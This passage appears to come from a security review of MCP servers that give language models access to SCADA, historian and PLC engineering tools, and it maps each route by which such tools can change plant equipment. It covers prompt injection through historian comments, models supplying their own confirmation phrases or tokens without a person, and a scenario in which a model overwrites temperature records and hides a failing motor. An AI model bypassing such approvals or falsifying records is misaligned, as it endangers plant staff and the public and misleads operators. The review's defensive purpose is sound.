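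Second, the user has to install the bridge. The tool that does this, `bridge_install`, is itself mutating, so the instructions have the user set `IGNITION_ALLOW_WRITES` to `true` and ask the assistant to run it. The user then checks that the bridge works, but the instructions don't include turning writes off again. An engineer who wants a model to read the tower level needs the bridge, and following these steps produces an MCP server that can also change the stop level. Setting the variable back to `false` and restarting the client would fix this, as would the manual installation that jsgorana documents separately.

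A read-only key wouldn't protect the stop level either. Tag writes apparently go through the bridge, which checks the shared secret instead of the key. To block them on the gateway, the owner would have to open the bridge in the Designer and remove the code that writes tags.

The two database tools also need a check. `db_query` treats a SELECT statement as a read and anything else as mutating. But `SELECT ... INTO` creates a new table in SQL Server, and some databases let a SELECT call a function that changes data. If the wrapper looks only at the first word, these statements will pass as reads. `db_run_named_query` runs a query saved in an Ignition project. Saved queries can update a database as well as read it, yet jsgorana labels the tool "Read-only by default" and it takes no `confirm` argument. An owner can test this by turning writes off and running a saved query that updates a test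 table. Connecting Ignition to the database through a read-only account would close both gaps, but that isn't an option if the plant's own screens need to write to that database.

### An administrator's login for two reading tools

Thirteen of Nodeblue's 17 tools need no connection to a gateway. All but one of these, a connection test, read a project folder or an exported zip file, so a model can explain the station's tags, screens, scripts and alarm settings from a copy. This works well when the model only gives advice and doesn't need live values, because it has no connection to the pumps.

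Setting the gateway's address with `--gateway-url` makes two more tools usable, one for current tag values and one for history. The last two, `write_tag` and `execute_script`, also require `--enable-writes`. Nodeblue introduced all four live tools in version 0.3 but added `--enable-writes` only in version 0.5. In versions with these tools before 0.5, setting the gateway address probably enables writes too.

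Nodeblue's example command for the reading tools logs in as `admin` with the password `changeme`. These are obviously placeholders, but the example suggests using an administrator's account, which can usually change projects and settings as well as read tags. An account restricted to the reading functions would be enough. The password is also part of the command that starts the program, so it may be stored in the client's configuration file and visible in the computer's list of running processes.

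Nodeblue's design does give the owner a control on the gateway. The live tools depend on four WebDev scripts that the owner has to create, for reading tags, writing tags, running scripts and querying history. An owner who wants the model only to advise can create just the scripts for reading tags and querying history. If someone later starts the program with `--enable-writes`, the model can call `write_tag`, but the gateway has no script to carry it out. This protection works only if the wrapper's login can't be used to create the missing scripts, which is another reason to avoid an administrator's account.

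Nodeblue describes live writes in this server as "opt-in flag, unaudited" and contrasts them with audited, human-approved writes in Nexus, its commercial product. The company has a commercial interest in that comparison, but its description of the free server matches the server's documentation.

### Three versions from WhiskeyHouse

WhiskeyHouse's first version, *Ignition MCP Server*, generated its tools from the gateway's description of its web API. These tools could activate a licence, restore a backup or import a project. This approach saves the wrapper's developer work, but the API largely determines which tools the model gets. The gateway builds the description from its current state and installed modules, according to Inductive Automation's *API Documentation*. If the wrapper rereads the description at each start and turns every route into a tool, installing an Ignition module could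 give the model new tools.

The second version, *ignition-mcp*, replaced these with 37 handwritten tools. Fifteen of them make changes, going by the descriptions in WhiskeyHouse's *API Reference*, but the script switch covers only `run_gateway_script`. Nine of the other 14 use the web API and need only a login with sufficient rights. They include `delete_project` and `set_project_resource`, which overwrites screens and scripts without confirmation. The default username is `admin` and the default password is `password`.

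The remaining five tools change tag values and definitions or acknowledge alarms. They stay off until the owner deploys WebDev scripts and gives the wrapper the scripts' addresses. But the script in the *WebDev Endpoint Setup Guide* that reads tag values also writes them, so an owner who sets its address to let the model read the tower level also enables `write_tag`. The script reads and writes in separate branches, so the owner can delete the writing branch before publishing the script.

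In that branch, the script also ignores the quality code that Ignition's write function returns for each tag to show whether the write succeeded. It returns the status `ok` whatever the code is. If Ignition refuses a new stop level without raising an error, the model will still report to the operator that the change succeeded.

The current version, WhiskeyHouse's *Ignition MCP Server*, passes calls to a command-line program named `ign`. None of the old settings work any more, so `IGNITION_MCP_ENABLE_SCRIPT_EXECUTION=false`, which used to keep script execution off, now has no effect, and the model has a tool called `script_run`. Owners will notice the upgrade, because the old start command no longer exists and WhiskeyHouse explains the changes. Destructive tools require `confirm: true`, but the server's documentation doesn't specify whether `script_run` is one of them.

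The new version can also act on more than one gateway. `ign` stores each gateway's address and credentials as a profile, and the tool `deploy_project` copies a project from one gateway to another, using two profile names that the model supplies. If `ign` has credentials for a production gateway, the model may be able to deploy a project there even when someone started the program with a test gateway's profile. Keeping the production credentials off the machine would prevent this. WhiskeyHouse intends the program for local development only, and the program has no login for MCP clients.

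### Tools that run any script

An owner can normally sort tools by what they do, allowing `read_tag` and blocking `write_tag`. A tool that runs whatever script the model sends can't be sorted this way, because its effect depends on the argument. Nodeblue's example for `execute_script` reads a conveyor's speed:

```python
system.tag.readBlocking(['[default]Conveyors/Line1/Speed'])
```

If the model replaces `readBlocking` with `writeBlocking` and adds a value, the same tool changes the speed. A user who chose "Always allow" after seeing several harmless scripts has also approved the script that writes.

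Searching a script for `writeBlocking` before running it would catch accidental calls to that function, but Python offers many ways around such a filter. A script can build the name from two strings, call a library function that does the writing, or change a database that another script reads. No program can work out in advance what every script will do. The owner should therefore treat the tool as a write tool, even if everyone intends only to read with it. Nodeblue does this by putting `execute_script` behind the same switch as `write_tag`.

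In WhiskeyHouse's second version, the usual precautions help little once the switch is on. The script in the setup guide runs the model's Python with all of Ignition's `system` functions available. It accepts a time limit but never enforces it, so an endless loop in the model's code would keep running. Its `dry_run` option returns the submitted text without analysing it. The log records only a short fingerprint of each script, so an investigator can't see what the model ran unless someone kept a copy. The role check that the guide recommends controls who can submit a script but not what the script does.

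A model that can save scripts may not need a tool that runs them. With the second version's `set_project_resource`, it could overwrite a function in the project's script library, and the gateway would run the new code the next time a screen or timer called that function. The switch for `run_gateway_script` doesn't prevent this. jsgorana's server raises a similar concern when writes are on. Perspective screens can contain scripts, so a model allowed to write only to `Station/StopLevel` could still publish a screen with a button that writes to another tag when an operator presses it.

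The official module is safer in this respect, because the model can supply arguments to a tool but can't alter its script. An engineer who has read the script knows what the tool can do, as long as the script doesn't run its arguments as Python or SQL. Tools can still do calculations for users. For example, a tool that takes only a number of hours can return the average tower level over that period without letting the model write any code.

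## Historian connectors: read tools over an interface that can also write

Historians keep records of the plant and SCADA systems run it, but some historians also send values back to the control system. Connecting an adviser to a historian instead of a SCADA system may therefore be less safe than it looks. The web interface of the AVEVA PI System, a widely used historian, accepts writes as well as reads.

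The PI System comes from OSIsoft, which the software company AVEVA bought in 2021. Its Data Archive stores each series of measurements as a named "PI point". Its Asset Framework (AF) arranges the points into a model of the equipment. For example, the pumping station's `Pump2` might have a `MotorTemp` attribute that refers to a point in the archive. AF also holds event frames, which mark periods such as a pump's start-up or a power cut.

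### The same address for reading and writing

Programs can reach all of this through PI Web API, which takes ordinary web requests. Each series has an identifier called a WebID, and a program reads the latest value like this:

```
GET streams/{webId}/value
```

To write a value, the program keeps the address, changes the method to POST and adds a body:

```
POST streams/{webId}/value

{"Timestamp": "2026-12-04T14:00:00Z",
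 "UnitsAbbreviation": "m",
 "Good": true,
 "Value": 4.5}
```

AVEVA's *Stream UpdateValue* lists "Replace" as the default option, which overwrites any value already stored for that time. Another option in AVEVA's programming library removes a stored value. The caller fills in the `Good` field, so a number that a model made up can enter the archive marked as a good measurement. PI Web API rejects a unit that doesn't fit the series, such as kilograms for a water level, but this check wouldn't catch a made-up level of 50 metres, because the unit is correct.

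A reply with code 204 means PI has applied the change. Code 202 means only that PI has accepted the value and may still be holding it in a buffer. A wrapper that treats both as success could report a change to an operator before PI has made it.

Stored values follow the same pattern. In *StreamApi*, a client library's reference, a GET request to `streams/{webId}/recorded` returns a range of values and a POST request to the same address writes many at once. Other requests change the structure of the system:

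| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Create a PI point | `POST dataservers/{webId}/points` |
| Edit equipment in the asset model | `PATCH elements/{webId}` |
| Delete equipment from the asset model | `DELETE elements/{webId}` |
| Send several requests together | `POST batch` |

Each request in a batch has its own method, so a batch may contain only reads or include writes. Everything that changes the PI System uses a method other than GET, so an owner can block writes by putting a web proxy in front of PI Web API that passes only GET requests. This also blocks batches of reads, because the batch itself is not sent as a GET request.

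### DisableWrites

PI Web API can also refuse writes itself if `DisableWrites` is set to true (the default is false). According to AVEVA's *Read-only mode*, callers then can't modify the PI System at all. AVEVA's *Configuration properties* describes the setting more narrowly, as disabling writes "to PI AF". If the narrower description is accurate, a caller might still be able to write to a point in the Data Archive, so an owner should try writing to a test point with the setting on.

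PI Web API keeps its settings as attributes in AF, which administrators edit in PI System Explorer. AVEVA's *Configuration at runtime* notes that some of these attributes don't exist until someone adds them, so if `DisableWrites` is missing, writes are presumably on. Anyone with permission to edit the attributes can turn writes back on without touching the computer that runs the MCP server.

Read-only mode applies to everyone who uses that installation of PI Web API. If the waterworks' laboratory enters its test results through the same installation, the setting would block those results too. The owner could install a second, read-only PI Web API for the model.

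`CorsMethods`, another setting in the same list, controls which HTTP methods web pages from other sites may use in a browser. It permits only GET and OPTIONS by default, but this doesn't block writes from an MCP server, which isn't a browser, so its POST requests go through.

Permissions on the connector's account can separately block writes. GE's *About Configuring OSI PI Data Archiver for OSI PI Distributor*, written for a program that sends data to PI, tells administrators to make the destination points writable and give the user write privileges. An owner can withhold those privileges from the connector's account, but this doesn't work with anonymous access because PI can't distinguish one caller from another. AVEVA recommends against anonymous access, according to *Audit and Configure PI Web API*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

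### How a stored value can move a pump

Most PI points receive data from the plant, but output points send data to it. AVEVA's *Output Points* gives the example of writing to a PLC register. The data is sent by a PI interface, a program that exchanges data between the Data Archive and outside equipment. One PI interface works with OPC DA, the Windows-based predecessor of OPC UA. To create an output point for this interface, an engineer sets the point's `location3` attribute to 2 and enters the OPC item's address in `instrumenttag`, according to OSIsoft's *Learn about output point configurations*.

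Suppose an engineer at the pumping station did this years ago so that a scheduling program could change the pumps' stop level through the historian. A model with a tool for writing to PI now sends 4.5 to that point. The interface detects the new value and writes it to the OPC server, which passes it to the PLC. The interface uses its own connection, so the model needs no account on the OPC server. Making the model's OPC UA account read-only would not prevent the change.

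Updating the point's latest value by any method triggers the output, even if the number stays the same, provided the new timestamp is later than the previous one. Correcting a reading from last week therefore doesn't trigger it. The interface sends only good values, but this offers little protection when the caller sets the `Good` field.

The point that triggers an output may look like an ordinary record. An engineer can name a separate source point in the output point's `sourcetag` attribute, and a new value in the source then goes to the PLC. To find every point that can change the plant, an owner has to list the output points and look up their source points.

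If an output point has no separate source, a model can't confirm the change by reading that point, because it holds the value the model wrote even if the PLC rejected it. OSIsoft recommends creating an input point for the same item and comparing the two.

Restarting an interface can also resend an old value. According to AVEVA's *Outputs*, an interface by default writes the current value of every output point to the equipment when it starts. If an operator has since returned the stop level to 5 metres on the SCADA screen, a restart would change it back to 4.5. The start-up option `/sio` prevents this.

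Another option, `/NoOutputs`, disables outputs for the whole interface. AVEVA's *PI point configuration* recommends disabling outputs if the plant doesn't need them, to prevent "accidental or malicious changes to the control system". If the plant needs some, an administrator can give the interface a list of permitted output points, with a minimum and a span for each. For the stop level, a minimum of 3 and a span of 2 would allow 3 to 5 metres and reject 50. The list, which is off by default, also stops anyone who can create PI points from using a new one to write to the PLC.

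Some plants don't have this route, because AVEVA's newer PI Adapter for OPC UA doesn't write outputs. A request on AVEVA's feedback site, *PI Adapter for OPC UA should be able to write outputs* (2022), asks for this feature so that users can send setpoints to equipment, and AVEVA has marked it "Future consideration". Outputs also exist outside PI. According to ABB's *OPC client*, ABB's historian can write values to an OPC UA server through output variables.

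### False records and the advice that follows

A write to the historian can do harm without reaching a PLC. Suppose the bearing of motor 2 is wearing out, and its temperature has risen from 71 °C to 78 °C over six weeks. An engineer preparing a report asks a model with write access to clean up the outliers, and the model replaces the highest readings with the average. The maintenance planner sees a flat line and doesn't schedule work on the motor.

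Altered values also make the model's own advice less reliable. The next time someone asks about motor 2, the model reads the false values and reasonably reports that the motor is healthy. A model that sees the plant only through the historian has nothing to compare the record with, whereas an operator can walk over to the pump and feel the heat. PI can also calculate efficiencies and detect events from stored values, so one altered series may affect several others.

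Hawkes (2026), an AVEVA product manager, warns in the presentation *AI Powered OT DevOps* that language models follow instructions in the material they read, and that nobody can reliably prevent this. Historians store text as well as numbers, including batch names and operators' comments, so someone who can write a comment could give the model instructions. If the same MCP client also has a tool that writes to the plant, the instruction could be to use that tool.

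### The OPC UA permission for changing history

In OPC UA, permission to change a variable's history is separate from permission to change its current value. Each variable has an access level, a number that adds up the kinds of access it allows. Traeger's *OpcAccessLevel Enum* gives the values:

| Access | Value |
|---|---|
| `CurrentRead` | 1 |
| `CurrentWrite` | 2 |
| `HistoryRead` | 4 |
| `HistoryWrite` | 8 |

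`HistoryWrite` controls access to the HistoryUpdate service. A variable with an access level of 13 (1 + 4 + 8) rejects an ordinary write but lets a client change its past values, so an auditor who tests only the Write service would mistake it for read-only. An adviser needs a level of 5, which lets it read current and past values. OPC UA servers that assign permissions by role can control changes to history more precisely, because the standard has separate permissions for inserting, modifying and deleting it.

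OPC Labs' *HistoryReadOrWrite Field* documents a programming constant that allows a client to read or update a variable's history. A developer who uses it to let clients read old values also accidentally lets them change those values, unless another permission prevents it.

AVEVA now also offers OPC UA access to PI through PI OPC UA Server. A default installation is read-only, but an administrator can configure it to write current values, according to AVEVA's *Principles of Operation*. PI Web API, by contrast, allows writes by default. With OPC UA access, the small OPC UA wrappers can connect to a historian without code changes. If an administrator has enabled writes, kukapay's `write_opcua_node` could write to an output point and, through it, to a PLC.

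### indyiq-pi-mcp

The open-source connector indyiq-pi-mcp runs on the user's own computer and sends requests to PI Web API. Pkg Stats' *indyiq-pi-mcp* reproduces the README for version 2.0.4, which lists eight tools and describes them all as read-only. The tools include ones for the PI System, AF elements and attributes, event frames, PI points and time series, as well as one that provides help text and one that stores the user's choice of database.

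The user enters a PI user name and password in the MCP client's configuration. The README doesn't specify a read-only account, so the connector may log in with one that also has write access.

The tool `pi_system` accepts `batch` among its resources, and PI Web API batches can include writes. If the connector lets the model compose the requests in a batch and doesn't check their HTTP methods, the model could write through a tool that the README calls read-only. The README doesn't explain how `batch` works, but a developer could check this quickly because all the tools are in one file, `tools.js`. An owner without a developer could check by submitting a batch that tries to write to a test point.

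The sample configuration for Claude Code also approves all eight tools in advance, so that Claude "never pauses to ask permission". This is reasonable while the tools only read. But the approval applies to a tool's name, and each tool covers several actions, which the model selects with an argument. If a later version added an `update` mode to `pi_stream`, the existing approval would cover it. As with midhunxavier's program, the sample commands don't specify a version.

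### Mitsubishi's turbines and AVEVA's own servers

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built its own MCP server for the PI System to help monitor gas turbines around the world. The server gives models access to AF tags, time series and event frames, according to AVEVA's conference session description, *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries*. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2023) reported that the fleet had 146 connected units and 680,040 PI tags in October 2023.

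All the uses in the description involve reading: answering questions in plain language, reducing manual work and improving monitoring. But the description doesn't list the tools or specify the account, so the server might still be able to write. The account matters more here than at a single station because, if it covers the whole fleet and has write permission, a faulty tool could alter the records of many turbines.

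AVEVA is developing its own MCP servers. *AVEVA AI* (Warda and Khounlavong, May 2026) describes a plan to let customers' AI agents access data from the PI System, AVEVA's cloud platform CONNECT, and AVEVA Historian, a separate product. Hawkes sketched the AVEVA Historian server with two tools, `search_tags` and `get_assets`. The sketch starts with measured values, their timestamps and their quality, and adds alarms and events later.

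On 2 September 2026, AVEVA scheduled a half-hour conference session on connecting AVEVA Historian through MCP. The session description (AVEVA, 2026) includes feeding time series to models, asking questions in plain language and "automated decision support". These uses need only read access. As with Mitsubishi's server, the description doesn't specify the tools or the account, so a buyer should ask AVEVA about both.

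The plans for the PI System may include write access. Afshari (2026), in *Roadmap insights for AVEVA PI System and AVEVA PI Data Infrastructure*, promises an MCP server with access to all PI data, context and events, and lists "system configuration" among the uses of AI with PI. A model could explain an existing configuration with read access alone, but it would need write tools to create points or edit the asset model. An owner who wants to use the model only for advice would need a way to leave those tools out.

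Even a model that only reads could overload a historian that operators rely on. In an example from Hawkes, a user asks about one boiler, and the model finds 200 and requests a month of history for all of them. When the request times out, the model tries again with each boiler separately. PI Web API limits each network address to 1,000 requests per second by default. That limit is far too high to stop a single model, but an administrator can lower it.

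### OPC Router: any connection can become a tool

OPC Router moves data between PLCs, OPC UA servers, databases and business software. An engineer sets up each transfer as a "connection", which starts when a trigger fires. One kind of trigger is a web request to OPC Router's REST plug-in. Since version 5.5, the plug-in can also expose these triggers to language models as MCP tools.

Connecting a PLC to OPC Router doesn't by itself give a model access to it. According to the documentation, an engineer has to choose which triggers to publish and give each tool a name, a description and an argument schema. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a page from the distributor Software Toolbox, makes the broader claim that any data source connected to OPC Router becomes accessible to AI tools.

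OPC Router's *Providing Production Data via MCP* gives a worked example of a tool that reports machines' output. The model supplies a start time, an end time and, optionally, the name of one machine. OPC Router then runs a stored procedure, a program saved in the database, and returns totals for each machine. The model can't send its own database commands, so it can do only what the procedure does.

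Other connections act on equipment. OPC Router's *REST Protocol* describes one in which a web request prints a label on a Zebra printer. An engineer could build a similar connection that writes a number to a PLC, and a model that called it would change the plant. Such connections may already exist, because companies use them to link ordering systems to production. According to the documentation for the worked example, an existing web endpoint may only need its MCP settings filled in to become a tool. At the pumping station, an engineer could spend a few minutes publishing an old endpoint that sets the stop level, and the adviser would then have write access.

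OPC Router's *REST Server* describes a setting that determines whether callers of the MCP endpoint need a single shared token or no credentials. This setting is separate from the password for ordinary web requests, so an engineer who has protected the web endpoints can still leave the MCP endpoint open.

OPC Router connects to the databases and equipment behind the endpoint with its own logins, which often need write permission for its other work. The caller's token doesn't restrict what those logins can do. For a tool like the production report, an owner can check that the stored procedure doesn't change any data, then create a second database login that can run only that procedure.

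## TIA Portal servers: from editing a project to downloading it into a controller

A model connected to an engineering tool can change a PLC's program as well as the values the program uses. At the pumping station, it could rewrite the rule that starts and stops the pumps. The new rule exists only in the project until a person or program downloads it into the PLC.

### Openness

Openness is Siemens' programming interface for TIA Portal. It lets another program open a project, export and import blocks (the units that make up a PLC program), compile them and download the result. Siemens built it for ordinary automation of engineering work. *TIA Portal Openness* (2023), Siemens' introduction for version 17, suggests using it to translate a project's texts, assemble whole projects from prefabricated parts, and compare a project with what the PLCs in the plant are running. Openness is free, and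 version 17 installs it by default. The MCP servers for TIA Portal are wrappers around it.

To use Openness, a program must run under a Windows user who belongs to the "Siemens TIA Openness" group. When a new program starts, TIA Portal also asks whether to allow it once, always or not at all. Neither check distinguishes between reading a project, editing it and downloading it, so an engineer who chooses "always" to let an MCP server read block names also allows any downloads the server can make.

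### From a block to a running pump

Suppose the station's program has a block named `PumpControl`, which stops the pumps when the tower level reaches 5 metres. An engineer asks a model to add a short delay so that a splash against the sensor doesn't stop the pumps early.

1. The MCP server exports the block through Openness, and the model reads it.
2. The model sends back a changed version. The server imports it, which replaces the block in the project.
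3. TIA Portal compiles the block. This catches mistakes such as a misspelt variable, but a block that stops the pumps at 50 metres compiles as well as one that stops them at 5.
4. The engineer or the model saves the project.
5. A download transfers the compiled program to the PLC, which then runs it.

Only the download changes the running machine. Siemens' *Readme TIA Portal Openness* (2025) says that a program can read a device's attributes while TIA Portal is online with the device, but can't write them. It also warns that importing a block can lose attributes such as start values, the values a PLC gives its variables when it initialises them. A model that re-imports a block to add a delay might therefore also lose a start value that someone had set for a particular station.

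### Who answers the questions before a download

According to *PLC and HMI Development with Siemens TIA Portal* (Bee, 2022), when an engineer clicks the download button, TIA Portal compiles the project, checks whether the download can go ahead, and asks the engineer for any decisions and a confirmation before it changes anything on the PLC. An error anywhere in the program stops the download.

A program that uses Openness starts the same process by calling a function named `Download`. According to Siemens' *TIA Portal Openness* (2019), the manual for version 16, the program supplies the connection to the PLC, a choice of hardware, software or both, and code that answers the questions an engineer would otherwise see in TIA Portal's dialogs. The manual includes an example for a PLC:

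| Question | Possible answers | Answer in Siemens' example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the PLC's modules first? | Stop all, or no action | Stop all |
| Start them again afterwards? | Start, or no action | Start |
| What is the password for write access? | The password | Taken from "a secure location" |
| Continue if the PLC's modules differ from the project's? | Accept all, or no action | None, so the download stops |
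| Continue if the PLC's protection level drops? | Continue, or no change | None, so the download stops |

The example raises an error for any question it doesn't recognise, and the error cancels the download. This is a good pattern for an MCP server. If a wrapper accepted everything, a model that chose the wrong network address could load one station's program into another station's PLC, even though TIA Portal had detected the hardware difference.

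Version 16 of Openness couldn't download to PLCs if Siemens' failsafe functions, which run safety programs such as emergency stops, were activated. The 2025 readme still mentions restrictions on failsafe work but refers to another manual for the details. Siemens has continued to develop Openness and published *TIA Portal Openness* (2026) for version 21 in March, so an owner should check the rules for the installed version.

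### Edits that wait for someone else's download

Suppose the model makes a mistake while adding the delay, and `PumpControl` now stops the pumps at 50 metres. The block compiles, and the engineer saves the project and goes on leave. Six weeks later, a colleague fixes an hour counter in a different block and clicks download. The PLC receives both the corrected counter and the model's mistake, and the tower overflows.

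A software download to Siemens' current PLCs normally includes every changed block, to keep the PLC program consistent. In the 2019 manual, the question about consistent blocks has only one permitted answer, so a program answering it can't leave out a suspect block. The colleague confirmed the download but had no reason to open `PumpControl`. The questions before a download cover matters such as stopping the PLC, passwords and hardware differences, and none of those in the manual requires the engineer to review changed logic.

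An edit to a project reaches the controller when someone later downloads the project, and that person may not know that a model was involved. In an advisory deployment, a tool that edits the project engineers download from is therefore a write tool, even if the MCP server can't download anything.

Changes outside the program's logic can also have a delayed effect. If a model changes the PLC's network address in the project, the PLC keeps its old address until someone downloads the hardware configuration. The PLC then switches to the new address, and the SCADA system may lose contact with it.

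A download can also change setpoints that nobody edited in the project. When an operator lowers the stop level to 4.5 metres on the SCADA screen, the PLC stores 4.5 as the current value, but the project keeps its start value of 5. Adding a variable to a block can make TIA Portal reinitialise the block's data at the next download. The stop level would then return to 5 metres, even though the model only added a variable for the delay.

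If a model leaves an edit unfinished, a single broken block can delay an engineer who needs to load an urgent fix, because an error anywhere in the project prevents a download.

The best protection is to compare the project with the PLC before each download. TIA Portal can list the blocks that differ, and `PumpControl` would have appeared on the colleague's list beside the hour counter. The list doesn't identify who made a change, so archiving the project before a model starts work on it also helps.

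### A preview and a token in TiaMcpServer

TiaMcpServer has no tool for downloading a project into a controller. *TiaMcpServer 2.0.0*, its page in the .NET package index NuGet, dates this version to 26 May 2026 and lists 42 tools for TIA Portal V21. Seventeen of them make changes, for example to a block, a tag, a network address or the saved project. Another 17 preview those changes, and the remaining eight read the project, search the hardware catalogue or compile.

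Each write needs a token from the matching preview. One of the package's examples creates a tag named `StartButton` for the input at address `%I0.0`:

1. The model calls `preview_create_tag` with the PLC, the tag table, and the new tag's name, data type and address.
2. The server returns a summary of the change, any differences from the present contents, and two hashes, which are short fingerprints of the request and of the project's current state. It also returns a token.
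3. The model calls `create_tag` with the same details, sets `confirm` to true and passes the token in an argument named `safetyToken`.
4. The server checks that the token is recent and unused, and that it belongs to this tool, project, target and request. It also checks that the project's state still matches the preview.
5. Openness creates the tag, and the server adds a record to a log file.

The tag now exists in the project the engineer has open, but the PLC hasn't changed. The server has a separate tool for saving, with its own preview and token, but the engineer's next save would also keep the tag.

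An accepted token proves that a person or program recently previewed this exact change and that the project hasn't changed since. If an engineer edits `PumpControl` after the model previews its own version, the server rejects the model's write instead of overwriting the engineer's work. Because each token works only once, a client that repeats a call after a lost reply can't make the same change twice.

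The token doesn't prove that a person has seen the preview. The server returns it to whatever called the preview tool, which is normally the model, and the model also fills in `confirm`. The instructions on NuGet include reviewing the preview, but no step requires a person to act. The model can therefore get a token and use it in its next call with nobody watching, unless the MCP client asks for approval. To involve a person, the server could show the token in its own window and have the engineer type it in.

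Even when the client asks for approval, the person may approve the wrong change. The approval prompt for `update_block_logic` shows the arguments of the write, which contain the whole new block. To see what the model changed, the person has to open the result of the earlier preview, which lists the differences.

The package describes no read-only setting, but an owner can block the 17 writing tools by name in the client and leave the others available. Starting the server with `--project` and a project's path also prevents later calls from using a different project.

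These limits apply only to calls that go through the MCP server. TiaMcpServer consists of two programs because Siemens' libraries need an older version of .NET than the part that handles MCP. The main program passes each request to a worker, which calls Openness. The package's instructions show how to send read requests directly to the worker from a command line. If only the main program checks tokens, a coding agent with command-line access could send the worker a write request without a token. A developer can read the source code to find out whether the worker also checks tokens.

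The log of successful writes has a similar weakness. It is stored in a folder that belongs to the Windows user, so a program running under that account could normally alter it.

The lack of a download tool also applies only to this version. The developer released eight versions between 27 April and 26 May 2026, and the usual installation command installs the newest. Owners should also check the program's name, because jheilingbrunner's *TIA-Portal MCP-Server*, a VS Code extension, also runs a file called `TiaMcpServer.exe`. It is a separate product for TIA Portal V20, and its examples export blocks and compile a program.

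### TiaCommander's 230 actions

TiaCommander, from the company SIA A4 Studio, can download a project into a controller. Glama's *TiaCommander* reproduces the documentation for version 3.42.0, which supports TIA Portal V17 to V20 and is free during its beta period. TiaCommander offers the model 230 functions, called actions, through 19 tools, and the model selects an action with an argument.

The tool `download_upload` has four actions: a download, an upload and a preliminary check for each. An upload copies a station from the plant into the project. A download goes the other way and can replace the program that runs the pumps. Without their other arguments, the two calls look like this:

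```json
{"name": "download_upload",
 "arguments": {"action": "upload_station"}}

{"name": "download_upload",
 "arguments": {"action": "download_to_device"}}
```

Many MCP clients store approvals by tool name, and uploads and downloads use the same tool. An engineer who chooses "Always allow" during an upload therefore also approves later downloads, while blocking the tool prevents both. The MCP server can't fix this with annotations, because an annotation describes a whole tool. To treat the two differently, a client would need rules for the `action` argument, or it would have to ask every time and rely on the person to read the arguments.

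Most of the other tools mix reading and editing too. `tag` can list tags or delete them, and `hardware` can report a network address or change it. Only a few leave the project's contents unchanged, such as `blocks_read` and `xref`, which finds where the program uses a block or tag. An adviser limited to these would still need `session` to connect to TIA Portal, which can also close a project and discard the engineer's unsaved work.

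The `admin` tool has an `open_file` action that opens a file with the Windows default application, which for some kinds of script means running the script. The action's description doesn't limit the file types, so an owner should block this tool or test which types it accepts.

As with indyiq-pi-mcp, approval of a tool also covers actions that the developer adds later. TiaCommander has grown quickly. The summary in another directory's entry, *TiaCommander*, still lists 16 tools and 166 actions, 64 fewer actions than version 3.42.0 offers.

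### A confirmation phrase that the model can read

`download_to_device` runs only if its `confirm` argument contains "I understand this will modify the PLC". The action's description includes this phrase, so the model can supply it without any input from a person. Requiring the phrase makes an accidental download less likely, because the model has to include a sentence about the consequences. But the phrase is no better evidence of a person's consent than TiaMcpServer's token, and unlike the token, it isn't tied to a particular version of the project.

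TiaCommander compiles the program before every download. By default it sends only software changes, doesn't stop the PLC's modules, doesn't reinitialise data blocks, and starts the PLC afterwards. The model can change all of these defaults through arguments. If a technician has stopped the PLC to work on a pump, a download with the default settings might start it again, so an owner should test this on a spare controller.

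The model can also choose which PLC receives the program. `configure_connection` normally uses the address in the project but accepts a different one. It also has a confirmation argument and an option named `skipConfirm`. Another action scans the network for PLCs.

According to its documentation, TiaCommander requires confirmation for downloads, uploads and the removal of unused library types. The documentation states that everything else stays within the project and is reversible before a download. But the detailed list of actions describes deleting a technology object, such as a motor axis, as "NOT reversible". Another action, marked "DESTRUCTIVE", applies library updates to all matching blocks and has no `confirm` argument. Importing a block over an existing one replaces the whole block, so anything the model leaves out returns to a default. TiaCommander restores the old block if the import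 fails, but not if the import succeeds with parts missing.

One of the newer actions, which changes a technology object's parameter, has a better safeguard. The model must supply the parameter's current value, and TiaCommander rejects the change if that value is wrong. The reply gives the old and new values and a command to undo the change. Like the token, this check catches a model working from outdated information, but it takes one call instead of two.

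### Live values, passwords and force tables

`live_data` reads current values from the PLC through a separate helper program instead of Openness. The Windows group and TIA Portal's access prompt therefore don't restrict it. None of its 11 actions writes to the PLC, so it could suit an adviser that needs the tower level as well as the program.

Some PLCs require a password for this, and TiaCommander can store one. It encrypts the password, ties it to the computer and never displays it. Any model that can call `connect` can still use the password, because the tool supplies it automatically. An engineer can type the password into TiaCommander's own window, which keeps it out of the conversation, or ask the assistant to save it, which sends it to the model first. If that model runs in the cloud, the password leaves the plant, as the machine's login did in the trial by Hofmann and colleagues.

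If the PLC has separate passwords for reading and for full access, an adviser should get only the read password. The documentation describes using stored passwords for live data but doesn't specify whether a download can use them too.

The `watch` tool edits two kinds of table. A watch table lists variables that an engineer wants to observe or change while testing. A force table holds inputs or outputs at fixed values, whatever the sensors measure or the program commands. The model can put a value into either table, but none of the tool's 14 actions applies a force, so an engineer has to do that in TIA Portal.

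A prepared force is another delayed write, and a dangerous one. Suppose a model adds a force table entry that holds the tower's level signal at 4 metres, and an engineer later starts forcing to test something else in the same table. If the model's entry is active, the PLC reads 4 metres however full the tower is. Once the pumps are running, they don't stop, because the signal never reaches their stop level of 5 metres.

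### T-IA Connect and the simulator

feelautom, in *T-IA Connect (Siemens TIA Portal)*, advertises 126 tools for TIA Portal V17 to V21 and includes downloading among their functions. It doesn't specify whether a download can reach a real PLC. The tools it names create and import blocks, compile a device, start a simulation and write tags in PLCSim Advanced, Siemens' software for simulating a PLC. In its description of the workflow, "Deploy" means importing a block into TIA Portal and compiling it there.

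An owner should assume that the download works on real equipment until a test shows otherwise. TIA Portal loads a simulated PLC and a real one in much the same way, and the main difference is the network connection the program selects. A tool built for the simulator may therefore need only a different connection to reach the pumps.

T-IA Connect can also run without showing TIA Portal on the screen. This suits automated testing, but an engineer at the same computer wouldn't see blocks changing. feelautom stresses that ordinary code, not the model, builds the file that TIA Portal imports, and promises "no AI hallucination" at that step. This prevents malformed files, but the model could still design a sequence that starts a pump against a closed valve, and the file would be valid.

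| | TiaMcpServer 2.0.0 | TiaCommander 3.42.0 | T-IA Connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 42 | 19, with 230 actions | 126 |
| Edits projects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Downloads | No tool listed | Yes, to real PLCs | Advertised, but the target is unclear |
| Check before a change | Preview and single-use token | Fixed phrase for downloads, various checks for other actions | Not specified |
| Can the client approve edits separately from reading? | Yes, by tool name | Often not | Unclear without the full tool list |

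### Closing the route to the PLC

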